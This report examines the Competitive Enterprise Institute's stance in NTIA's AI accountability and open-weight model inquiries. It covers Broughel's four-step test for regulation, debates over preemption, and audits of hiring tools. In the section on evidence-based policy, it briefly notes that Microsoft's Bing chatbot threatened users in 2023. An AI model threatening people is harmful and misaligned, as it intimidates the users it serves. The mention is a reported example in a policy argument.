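# The Competitive Enterprise Institute and the NTIA inquiries on AI accountability and open-weight models

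## The two NTIA inquiries and what CEI put on record

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), founded in 1984, is a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C. In *CEI Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023), it describes itself as a non-profit research and advocacy organization with a pro-market view of regulation. Writing to federal agencies is a large part of its work. *Regulatory Comments*, its online list of these submissions, has roughly 650 entries. Those from the spring of 2023 include comments on washing machines, stoves, credit card late fees and non-compete clauses.

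In 2023 and again in 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public for advice on AI policy. NTIA is a US Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and it has no power to regulate AI. Both times it used a request for comment, a published list of questions with a deadline. Anyone may answer some or all of the questions, and the answers go into a public file, called a docket, on Regulations.gov.

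Most of CEI's comments respond to proposed rules, where the agency has a draft it intends to make binding and critics can attack that draft. NTIA had no draft and promised to write a report, so commenters could only try to influence the report's recommendations.

The first of NTIA's two reports, Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), is not binding, but its eight recommendations could still change what other federal agencies do. Some of those agencies already have the authority to demand independent evaluations of AI products in their fields. One recommendation concerns the terms the government sets for its suppliers. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, said that not all of the recommendations required legislation and that the agency was working with Congress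 on those issues. Meanwhile, a bipartisan Senate bill led by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would have created a body of industry experts to guide the Commerce Department on AI standards. NTIA's second report could influence policy more directly because it was addressed to the President.

### What NTIA asked, and who answered

NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) on April 13, 2023, under docket number NTIA-2023-0005, and accepted public comments until June 12. The request concerned what NTIA called AI assurance, meaning reliable evidence for people outside a company that an AI system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. Its 34 questions covered ways to produce such evidence, including audits, which examine a system or its developer against stated criteria and are usually done by an independent party, and certifications, which formally state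 that a system or firm meets a standard. NTIA also asked about regulatory requirements, including licensing, under which an activity is forbidden until the government permits it.

In its request, NTIA started from the premise that audits and assessments can build trust, and asked how to develop a "productive AI accountability ecosystem." It also asked which goals might not suit requirements or standards at all, and how supposed accountability measures might hide risks instead of reducing them. An institute that doubts the value of mandatory audits could have answered those questions without disputing the terms of the inquiry.

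Shortly after the deadline, NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments. The web version of its later report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), lists over 1,440 unique comments. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organizations or people in an institutional role. Industry made up about 48% of the institutional group, nonprofit advocacy 37%, and academic and other research organizations 15%.

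Imbue, an AI company that had also filed a comment, downloaded the docket and sorted the comments independently. Its *Where are the good policy ideas?* counts 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 76 nonprofits and 27 academic groups, which is close to NTIA's total. Imbue found that companies and their associations generally favored self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. It noted an obvious exception for nonprofit and research groups whose mission is to limit the reach of government, a category that includes CEI.

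The second inquiry began with an executive order of October 30, 2023, in which President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public, through NTIA, about powerful AI models whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model, and a model is called open-weight if its developer lets everyone download them. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models," which are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

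NTIA posted its questions, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on its website on February 21, 2024. The Federal Register published them on February 26, leaving 30 days until the March 27 deadline. The docket number was NTIA-2023-0009. Several questions were factual, such as how long it takes an open model to match a closed one, or whether anyone can regain control of weights after their release. Others concerned policy, including what part the government should play in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights.

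NTIA (2024) received 332 comments. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, gives 362 in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, but 332 is the better number because NTIA repeated it in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. On July 30, 2024, NTIA recommended monitoring open models without mandatory restrictions.

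### The search for a CEI filing

CEI has no known filing in either docket and is not known to have signed a joint letter to NTIA, though it may have done either.

The main evidence for the first inquiry is CEI's own record of its work. The entries from March 17 to May 17, 2023 include no comment to NTIA. *Outreach*, a broader list that also covers letters, includes none from June 26 to July 11, and *Regulatory Comments* includes none from July 11 to September 20. These entries don't cover May 18 to June 25, a period that includes the June 12 deadline.

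The gap is worse than it looks because CEI lists its comments after a delay that varies. A Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023) letter to the White House budget office is dated May 30 but listed under July 3, while another comment from that year was listed after two days. A filing made on June 12 would have appeared in the July entries if the delay was five weeks, and no such filing is there. If the delay was a few days, the listing would have fallen in the missing weeks.

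There is even less evidence on the second inquiry. Six entries in *Regulatory Comments* from around early 2024 include no comment to NTIA, but only one has a visible date, February 23, and the entries may end before the March 27 deadline.

In the first inquiry, several free-market groups, including the John Locke Foundation and the James Madison Institute, cosigned the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. CEI did not. In the second, the Open Source Initiative summarized a selection of comments that included two from groups with similar leanings, the R Street Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics, and none from CEI. The selection covers only a small part of the docket, so CEI's absence from it is weak evidence that CEI did not comment.

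CEI could still have filed a comment that has not been found. Imbue noticed that some organizations' comments had been submitted under an individual's name, and a CEI fellow could have done the same. NTIA published an index matching commenters' names to docket numbers in the first inquiry, and checking it name by name would provide far better evidence than CEI's lists. The case that CEI filed nothing does not rest on such a check, on the endnotes of NTIA's two reports, where a citation to CEI would settle the question, or on the signatures under *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a joint letter from civil society groups and academics in the second inquiry.

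If CEI did stay out, it did so despite knowing the agency and being interested in AI. On May 23, 2022, Alex Reinauer, a research fellow at the institute, filed comments with NTIA on competition among mobile apps, and CEI put them in *Regulatory Comments* eleven days later. CEI had also commented to the White House science office on the national plan for AI research. On October 10, 2023, James Broughel and John Berlau wrote for CEI to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the use of predictive data analytics by brokers and investment advisers. By December 5, Broughel had also commented on the budget office's draft memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, as *Regulatory Comments* records. A preference for commenting only on proposed rules is an unlikely explanation, since in April 2022 CEI answered a request for information on "junk fees" from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

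### The status of *Rules for Robots*

CEI's fullest known statement on these questions is therefore a think-tank report, James Broughel's *Rules for Robots* (2023). Broughel, an economist who studies regulatory institutions and how regulation affects growth, was a senior fellow at CEI when the report came out. The report offers a general framework for judging proposals to regulate AI, centered on a four-step test. Its chapters run from a taxonomy of risks to a review of current proposals and do not follow NTIA's 34 questions.

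The date of *Rules for Robots* has to be inferred partly from its text. The paper cites a Senate framework of September 7, 2023, so it was unfinished until at least then, almost three months after NTIA's first deadline. It also says that NTIA "is producing a report on AI policy development," so it was written before that report appeared on March 27, 2024. Broughel describes the budget office as still working on its AI guidance for agencies and mentions no draft, which suggests the paper was written before Broughel commented on a draft by December 5, 2023. The most likely date is autumn 2023, too late for the first inquiry and some months before NTIA asked about open weights.

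The report has little connection to NTIA. Broughel cites the 2023 request for comment in an early note, as one source for the remark that federal agencies are "enacting guidelines" on AI. That description is loose, since the request consisted of questions. The Justice Department's website hosts a copy of the report, so it reached at least one federal agency, but there is no sign that anyone sent it to NTIA.

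CEI has presented some comments as the institute's views and others as more personal, so it is unclear how far one fellow's report represents the institute. In *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the White House science office in 2025, CEI said the comments represented "the views of CEI as an organization." But the author of the 2023 comment on Circular A-4, the budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, writes in the first person as an attorney employed by CEI. Filings to NTIA could mix the two approaches. R Street's answer to the first inquiry is titled *Comments of the R Street Institute*, but Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, wrote it and introduced himself by name in it.

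*Rules for Robots* falls somewhere in between. In *'Rules for Robots' report offers framework for AI regulation*, CEI called it a "new Competitive Enterprise Institute report" and praised it, in the institute's own voice, as a way to head off a "fear-driven rush to regulate," but credited the conditions for regulation to Broughel. Broughel also wrote, alone or with a colleague, both comments on AI that CEI listed that autumn, so the report is unlikely to have conflicted with the institute's views.

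It is reasonable to attribute to CEI a general suspicion of hasty rules and a demand for evidence before the government acts. The specific positions, especially the concessions, are safer to attribute to Broughel. He accepts that regulation will be necessary in some cases where current law is inadequate and markets fail substantially, and he thinks long-term existential risks from AI will probably need special and "potentially more aggressive solutions." CEI's announcement mentions neither these risks nor the more aggressive solutions.

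## The evidence CEI asks for before AI is regulated

Broughel's four-step test requires anyone who proposes a rule to show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list different ways to reach it, and rank them. The steps come mainly from two documents on how federal agencies should justify their rules: Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, and the 2003 version of Circular A-4. Broughel says regulators follow these principles inconsistently. He wants Congress and international bodies to follow them too, because a vague statute leaves the hard questions to regulators.

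### The four steps

In the first step, Broughel asks for evidence of a market failure. He defines this as consumers or businesses having needs that someone could meet at an acceptable price, but that go unmet because of obstacles such as missing information. He also accepts evidence of a government failure, an inefficiency that government itself causes. Either way, the problem must be severe or systemic, so a few isolated examples aren't enough. The regulator must then explain what causes the problem and support that explanation with evidence.

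Broughel's example is a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than people of other races. A regulator could have auditors review the output by hand and correct the mistakes. Broughel compares this to mopping the floor under a leaky roof, because the system will keep making the same errors. If the errors come from training data that underrepresents some groups, the remedy is better data.

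That is sensible engineering, but the example doesn't identify the market failure or explain why the developer hadn't already collected better data. Perhaps buyers can't see error rates for each group, or perhaps the people the system misidentifies are not its customers. A disclosure rule might fix the first problem but do little for the second. Also, nobody can show that there is a problem until someone measures the error rates, and a developer may have no reason to publish them.

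In the second step, the regulator sets a measurable goal, chooses in advance the data that will track it, and picks interim milestones. The third step is a broad list of options. Broughel starts with doing nothing, which also serves as the baseline, then considers cutting existing rules, relying on self-regulation, using soft law (guidelines and voluntary agreements without legal force), and applying existing laws. New rules come after these, beginning with the most flexible. He would rather require a self-driving car to recognize objects with a certain accuracy than to carry a particular sensor, and he ranks certification above licensing. He lists nine options for the safety of self-driving cars, one of which is mandatory testing before deployment.

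He offers three methods for the final ranking:

- Cost-benefit analysis converts all the gains and losses from a policy into dollars and compares them. Broughel warns that ideology can drive the numbers, and that analysts should also check who bears the costs, since small businesses can suffer disproportionately.
- Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the goal as given and compares the price of reaching it. If one rule prevents 1,000 frauds for $10 million and another prevents 300 for $6 million, the first is better, at $10,000 per fraud against $20,000. The method can't tell anyone whether the goal was worth pursuing.
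- Risk-risk analysis compares the risks that a policy reduces with the risks that it increases. A safety rule that raises energy prices, for example, can damage people's health and cancel some of its own benefit.

### Existential risk and the eight scenarios

Cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to human extinction, because even a small chance of preventing it seems to justify almost any expense. For these risks, Broughel borrows a second framework from CEI's founder, Fred Smith, who wrote about global warming in a 1997 CEI book on the Kyoto Protocol. Broughel applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of activities.

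The framework begins with the scientific question of whether AGI is feasible and, if so, when. The economic question is whether the risk is existential, moderate or benign. Calling it existential requires showing that widespread and irreversible harm is possible and relatively likely under certain conditions. The political question is whether policy can achieve the desired outcome, and at what cost.

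Only then does Broughel choose between prevention, which relies on top-down regulation, and resilience, which relies on markets. He argues that prevention tends to leave society poorer, and so less able to cope with other dangers. It can also backfire, since a pause on AI development might stop well-intentioned firms while North Korea or a terrorist group carried on. On the other side, he grants that society may get only one chance to deal with an existential risk. His answers for the possible combinations are these:

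| Is AGI feasible? | Risk | Can policy achieve the desired outcome? | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at high cost | Either |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at low cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at high cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at low cost | Either |
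| Yes | Benign | No policy needed | Resilience |

Resilience is the only answer in four of the eight scenarios, and prevention is never the only answer. Broughel concludes that, if anything, resilience should be the default.

This doesn't follow. In two of the four scenarios where resilience wins, there is no danger, because AGI is either impossible or benign. In the other two, prevention is assumed not to work. An advocate of prevention could accept all four results. The table leaves the choice open wherever there is both a danger and a workable policy. The score also depends on how finely Broughel divides the scenarios. If he merged high and low cost, resilience would win four out of six, and if he used three levels of cost, it would win four out of ten.

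The bigger problem is that counting scenarios ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. Suppose the dangerous but preventable scenarios have a combined probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that prevention costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the loss. Prevention is worth it on average when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose *p* is 5%, *C* is 1, and prevention removes the whole loss. If *L* is 100, prevention saves 5 on average and is worth it, even though it is wasted 19 times out of 20. If *L* is 10, it saves only 0.5 on average and isn't worth it. The formula also covers Broughel's worry about backfiring, since *r* is negative if a pause makes disaster more likely. But then the argument is about the size of *r*, which the table doesn't estimate.

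Broughel also bases his default on a presumption of liberty, which is a reasonable tie-breaker when the two strategies cost about the same. He adds that the United States roughly met its Kyoto emissions target without joining the treaty. But that is a single case, and his own first step would have him reject it as an anecdote. It also concerns whether a country can cut emissions without a treaty, not whether it can absorb a catastrophe.

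### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Broughel also doubts the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. He agrees with critics such as the law professor Cass Sunstein that it gives no real guidance, because acting against one risk creates others. He cites golden rice, a crop engineered to address vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and he thinks countless people died as a result. CEI fellow Wayne Crews returns to this theme in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, where he credits America's lead in AI to "innovation, not precautionary regulation."

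Broughel concedes that the most stringent oversight can make sense when harms are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

Broughel is much less receptive to arguments from tiny probabilities. He uses "Pascal's mugging", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the claim that any cost is worth bearing if it reduces even the remotest chance of human extinction. In response, he looks past the cost-benefit calculation and demands empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the solution will work. If the case for action meets those demands, he accepts that there may be good reasons to spend heavily.

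This is a good defense against far-fetched threats. But people who worry about AI catastrophe often don't think the probability is tiny, and calling their argument a mugging assumes they are wrong. A strict reading of step one could also rule out precaution in the cases where Broughel allows it, because nobody can observe human extinction and regulate afterward. He needs a standard of evidence for harms that are likely but have never happened, and he doesn't give one.

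Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to this kind of demand more generally. They were responding to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the investor Martin Casado, among others. They argue mainly that insisting on strong evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get, partly because AI companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the incident. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, since the documents can hurt them in court. A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Industries have also exploited calls for more evidence before, notably on tobacco and climate change.

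Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute, and had proposed partial versions of two more.

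*Rules for Robots* already contains CEI's best reply. Broughel expects early signs of trouble before any AI apocalypse, and thinks that as AGI approaches, it will become clearer which risks are credible. He puts the burden of proof on advocates of preemptive regulation because, in his view, markets and a presumption of liberty have worked well for the internet. He also warns that disclosure rules can expose trade secrets or subject companies to intrusive audits, and that rules accumulate in ways that favor large firms.

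The point about costs is fair. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" without estimating it. Most of their historical examples are also cases where the people raising the alarm were right, whereas caution about golden rice may have done great harm. The appeal to early signs is weaker. Broughel himself says waiting may not work for existential risks, and a warning is of limited use if the company that receives it keeps the details private.

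The two positions overlap, because Broughel counts information gaps among the causes of market failure and lists disclosure among the more flexible kinds of regulation. A regulator could therefore use his test to justify incident reports by showing that outsiders can't find out how often AI systems fail, without first proving that the failures cause serious harm. The two sides would still disagree about whether the information is worth the cost of collecting it.

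### The case for federal preemption

CEI has since made an ambitious proposal of its own, in a comment sent to the White House science office on October 27 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2025). In the comment, which is mostly about antitrust, Alex Reinauer and Jessica Melugin also urge a uniform federal framework for AI. They call federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, probably the best thing Congress could do for AI. They argue that much of AI is interstate commerce and therefore a federal matter, and that state rules put American companies at a disadvantage in competing with China. They count approximately 1,000 AI-related state bills "enacted or pending."

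Broughel had warned in 2023 that the states might produce a patchwork of rules, so the proposal is consistent with *Rules for Robots*. It is less clear that the proposal meets that report's standard of evidence. Broughel applies his test to legislation and asks for proof of government failures as well as market failures, so the test seems to cover preemption, though a defender could say that preemption should need less evidence because it removes regulation.

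The bill count is poor evidence of a problem because it combines laws with proposals. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined a similar figure and found that roughly 40% of the bills weren't really about AI. About 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, and about 80% of state bills never become law. If those rates hold for CEI's 1,000 bills, about 600 concern AI, 60 of those put specific requirements on developers, and 12 become law. This estimate is rough and leaves out rules for businesses that use AI, which also face compliance costs.

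Other counts suggest the real number is far below 1,000. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), an article in favor of preemption, cites about 100 measures that 38 states passed in 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 enacted bills, but that includes budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Dean Ball, who served in the White House office that CEI was addressing, thought only a few dozen of the 1,000-plus bills were substantive regulation.

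CEI cites only one article for its claim that state rules impose a heavy compliance burden, and that article covers one California bill, AB 1018, which would have regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, asked four AI language models to estimate the cost of compliance. Most of the estimates fell between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, but they ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. Rinehart calls them rough and says the totals for the whole economy are sure to be too high. The article also includes firmer numbers from the state's fiscal analysis, including a one-time cost of $42 million for the University of California's health system and about $24 million in ongoing costs.

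The bill was not law when CEI filed. Its sponsor had paused it on September 12, more than six weeks earlier, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). By August 2026 it was active again with much narrower provisions, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026).

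To show the cost of a patchwork, CEI needed to estimate how much companies spend because state laws differ or conflict. Even a perfect estimate for AB 1018 would not measure this, because it would cover only the cost of one strict law. A uniform federal law with the same requirements would cost a firm that operates only in California just as much.

CEI does even less on the other three steps. It sets no measurable goal for preemption and doesn't compare it with alternatives, such as the dormant Commerce Clause, which it cites in its footnotes. That doctrine lets courts strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce even if Congress hasn't acted. CEI also doesn't consider what people would lose if the state laws disappeared, so it has no basis for a ranking. A few paragraphs in a comment about antitrust can't hold a full regulatory analysis, and CEI does refer readers to testimony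 that Melugin gave Congress in April 2025. Still, by Broughel's standard, CEI asserts that there is a problem and goes straight to a solution.

CEI later asked for somewhat less. In December 2025, when President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, Melugin called for preemption of "most" state AI regulation in CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*. The next month, Melugin signed a coalition letter to Congress, according to the list of names in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). In the letter, published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the signers ask only for temporary preemption of "certain" state laws while Congress works on a national framework. The letter includes no cost figures, but its time limit is an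 improvement by Broughel's criteria, since he favors rules that expire unless good evidence supports renewing them.

Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026). There was still no preemption statute as of November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues want rules in all three areas as sources of evidence, so the bill's effect on what regulators know would depend on the federal requirements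 that replaced the state ones. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants "floor preemption," which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Companies would then still face different rules in different states, which CEI wants Congress to end.

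## Audits, certification and licensing

NTIA's first inquiry was largely about audits, but commenters used the word to mean very different things. According to Goodman, the accounting firm PwC told the agency that calling a review an audit without referring to accepted standards leaves readers unsure how thorough the review was and how qualified the reviewer was.

To see how audits differ from the alternatives, suppose a company sells software that decides which job applicants get an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.8. US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The tool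 just meets this four-fifths rule, which is only a rule of thumb.

A government that worries about the tool has at least five instruments:

| Instrument | Who acts | Is it compulsory? | What happens if the tool does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The vendor or employer publishes facts about the tool, such as its selection rates | It can be | Nothing directly, though applicants, buyers or courts may react |
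| Audit | An examiner, usually independent, tests the tool against stated criteria | It can be | The vendor gets a bad report, and a penalty only if some other rule adds one |
| Certification | An independent body checks whether the tool meets a standard | It can be | The vendor gets no certificate, but can still sell the tool unless the law requires one |
| Registration | The vendor gives a regulator basic details about itself and the tool | Usually | Nothing, because the regulator only keeps a list, but it can penalize vendors that don't register |
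| Licensing | A regulator decides whether the vendor may sell the tool | Yes | The vendor can't sell it |

Audits, certification and licensing overlap. Goodman describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. An annual audit would have much the same effect if employers had to stop using any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8.

### Broughel's ranking

Broughel is most enthusiastic about self-regulation. In *Rules for Robots* he commends the internal safety efforts of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and argues that companies often have strong reasons to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputation. He expects this "regulation by markets" to be faster and more precise than government regulation. He also welcomes soft law, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidance on AI risk and the Biden administration's July 2023 agreement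 with leading AI companies. But he complains that the agreement didn't specify what kind of tests the companies would run or what would count as safe or unbiased.

Broughel's preference for flexible rules also explains why he favors disclosure over rules about design. The vendor of the hiring tool might have to reveal part of its code, but could write the code however it liked. He considers both registration and certification less burdensome than licensing, but doesn't estimate the cost of any of them.

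Broughel criticizes licensing most harshly. He thinks any proposal that makes companies get "a permission slip from the government" before entering a market deserves "extreme skepticism." To overcome that skepticism, advocates would have to show a clear path to success, give small businesses and open-source projects some flexibility, and make the rules easy to repeal.

His position on audits is less clear. He writes that "something similar goes for audit proposals," but moves on without explaining why. In his conclusion he predicts that "extreme proposals" for auditing bodies would help the largest companies. Yet he says strict audit regimes might be justified for existential risks, and he is open to laws that mandate testing and impact assessments if good evidence informs them. He seems to place a heavy burden of proof on anyone proposing mandatory audits, without ruling them out.

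### Does the case against licensing apply to audits?

Broughel says little about audits, so the case against them has to come mostly from his case against licensing. He cites studies of occupational licensing, which stops people from working in certain professions without a permit. According to these studies, it keeps out competitors and often does little for quality or safety. He also warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's rules come to serve the companies it oversees, often at the expense of their rivals. He cites economist George Stigler's 1971 article on capture and a history of it at the Federal Communications Commission. He thinks the danger is greater in a market that a few large companies dominate.

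It is reasonable to be suspicious when large companies ask for licensing, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. But OpenAI's comment to NTIA, which Goodman quotes, suggested licenses for models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe." A rival that was still catching up might not need a license, so the rule could burden the leading companies most. The risk of capture would remain, because those companies could still influence what counts as safe.

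The analogy with licensing is weaker for audits that have no pass mark. A licensing board can keep a new competitor out of the market, but the vendor in the example could start selling its tool whatever the auditor found.

The argument about cost does apply to audits, because their fixed costs burden small companies more. A $100,000 audit would cost 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. Broughel's remedy, lighter requirements for small businesses, would help.

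Commenters disagreed about how much an audit costs. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars," while the Certification Working Group called the cost modest compared with that of developing an AI system. In R Street's filing, Thierer cites six-figure costs and attributes them to a 2021 study for the European Commission. But he presents them as the cost of meeting the mandates in the European Union's AI Act, so they don't show what an audit alone would cost.

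Capture can happen with audits too, because an auditor that depends on companies for business has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that reported whether hiring tools had "passed" its standards, sometimes without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything. In such a case the audit is worthless, whereas Broughel's worry about licensing is that it shuts out competitors.

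One response is for the government to decide who is qualified to audit, which is directly comparable to occupational licensing. In NTIA's report, Goodman recommends work on certification standards for auditors. One commenter noted that only a few people and organizations have the expertise to audit the most advanced models. If strict credentials became compulsory, those few could charge high prices and lobby to keep others out. Broughel's argument against mandatory audits may apply best to compulsory credentials, though he doesn't make that connection himself.

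### NTIA's case for requiring evaluations

In NTIA's March 2024 report, Goodman recommends that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI "as needed." A system is high-risk if the way it will be used is likely to harm people's rights or safety. Some systems would need an evaluation before release and more afterward.

Goodman accepts that companies have better access to their own systems and that internal evaluations are currently more mature than independent ones. But companies may evaluate themselves too leniently, and they often keep the results private. One commenter argued that market incentives, if they have any effect, probably favor lax audits. Goodman expects mandatory evaluations to expose false claims and encourage better methods.

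NTIA's proposal could be fairly modest in practice. Goodman suggests that an audit could check whether a system does what the company claims. For the hiring tool, this might mean checking whether high scorers do better at the job. Employers who can't check this themselves lack information, which is one of the causes of market failure that Broughel recognizes. A fuller audit would also look at the quality of the data, the company's internal controls and documentation, and whether the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

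Goodman also takes several of the objections seriously. The report acknowledges the shortage of technical standards and the cost to small businesses, calls it impractical to require certification for all AI, and warns that licensing could favor established companies. NTIA and Broughel therefore have similar views on licensing. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Goodman wants companies to show that their systems are trustworthy and work as claimed, whereas Broughel wants advocates of regulation to show that there is a problem.

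Other free-market groups took a position close to Broughel's. The Center for Growth and Opportunity urged NTIA to acknowledge the accountability that markets already provide and to identify any lasting market failures. Thierer wanted the government to encourage audits but not require them. He argued that auditing an algorithm is nothing like checking whether the numbers in a company's accounts add up, because people disagree about what values such as fairness mean. He also said that agencies would need authority from Congress to mandate audits, and that mandates could lead to political interference with online speech.

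Thierer argued that the field was immature, quoting a 2022 paper Goodman had co-written, which said that the basics of auditing needed more work before audits could "reliably address algorithmic harms." But Goodman later became the principal author of NTIA's report, which responds to the same problem by calling for federal investment in test data, computing power and trained evaluators, along with requirements for high-risk systems. Thierer's point is a good reason not to attach heavy penalties to audit results yet. It is a weaker objection to checking a vendor's specific claims, since the vendor has already said what its product does.

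Advocacy groups on the other side wanted NTIA to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, recommended specific disclosures that companies should have to make, according to its own summary (EPIC (2023)). In a framework that Goodman quotes, EPIC, Accountable Tech and AI Now argue that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies' good will or on audits after release, and that companies "should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful." Taken literally, this requirement is close to licensing and very hard to meet, because a vendor could not prove that a hiring tool never harms anyone, any more than an employer could prove it about human interviewers.

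Goodman also cites the Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, which argued in its filing that industry's "sparse patchwork of voluntary measures" isn't enough. Consumer Reports called for mandatory independent testing of high-risk AI but warned regulators not to rely on such mechanisms alone. It also wanted due process rights for individuals and bans on technologies that are too risky to deploy. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023) likewise recommended several overlapping mechanisms. In the hiring example, an audit could show that the tool's ratio is 0.8, but this wouldn't help a rejected applicant who couldn't challenge the decision.

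### New York City's hiring law

New York City began requiring audits in July 2023, when its Local Law 144 took effect. Broughel warned soon afterward that the law's costs "could well end up being substantial," but he gave no estimate and had almost no experience to draw on.

The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race. It must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law requires disclosure but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool after an audit with very poor results unless another discrimination law prohibits it.

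Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Coverage depends partly on how much weight they give the software's output, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

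The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by not posting an audit, since some may not have used such software. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be rational, because a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which can cost far more than the law's fines. The researchers put the theoretical maximum for those fines at $547,500 a year.

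Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

Even the good ratios may be unreliable, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advanced *s* of the *n* applicants known to be women, and the sex of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all *x* were women, the true selection rate for women would be between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), depending on how many of them advanced. With 20 unknown applicants in the earlier example, the rate for women could range from 40/120 to 60/120. If the rate for men stayed at 0.5, the impact ratio could range from 0.67 to 1.

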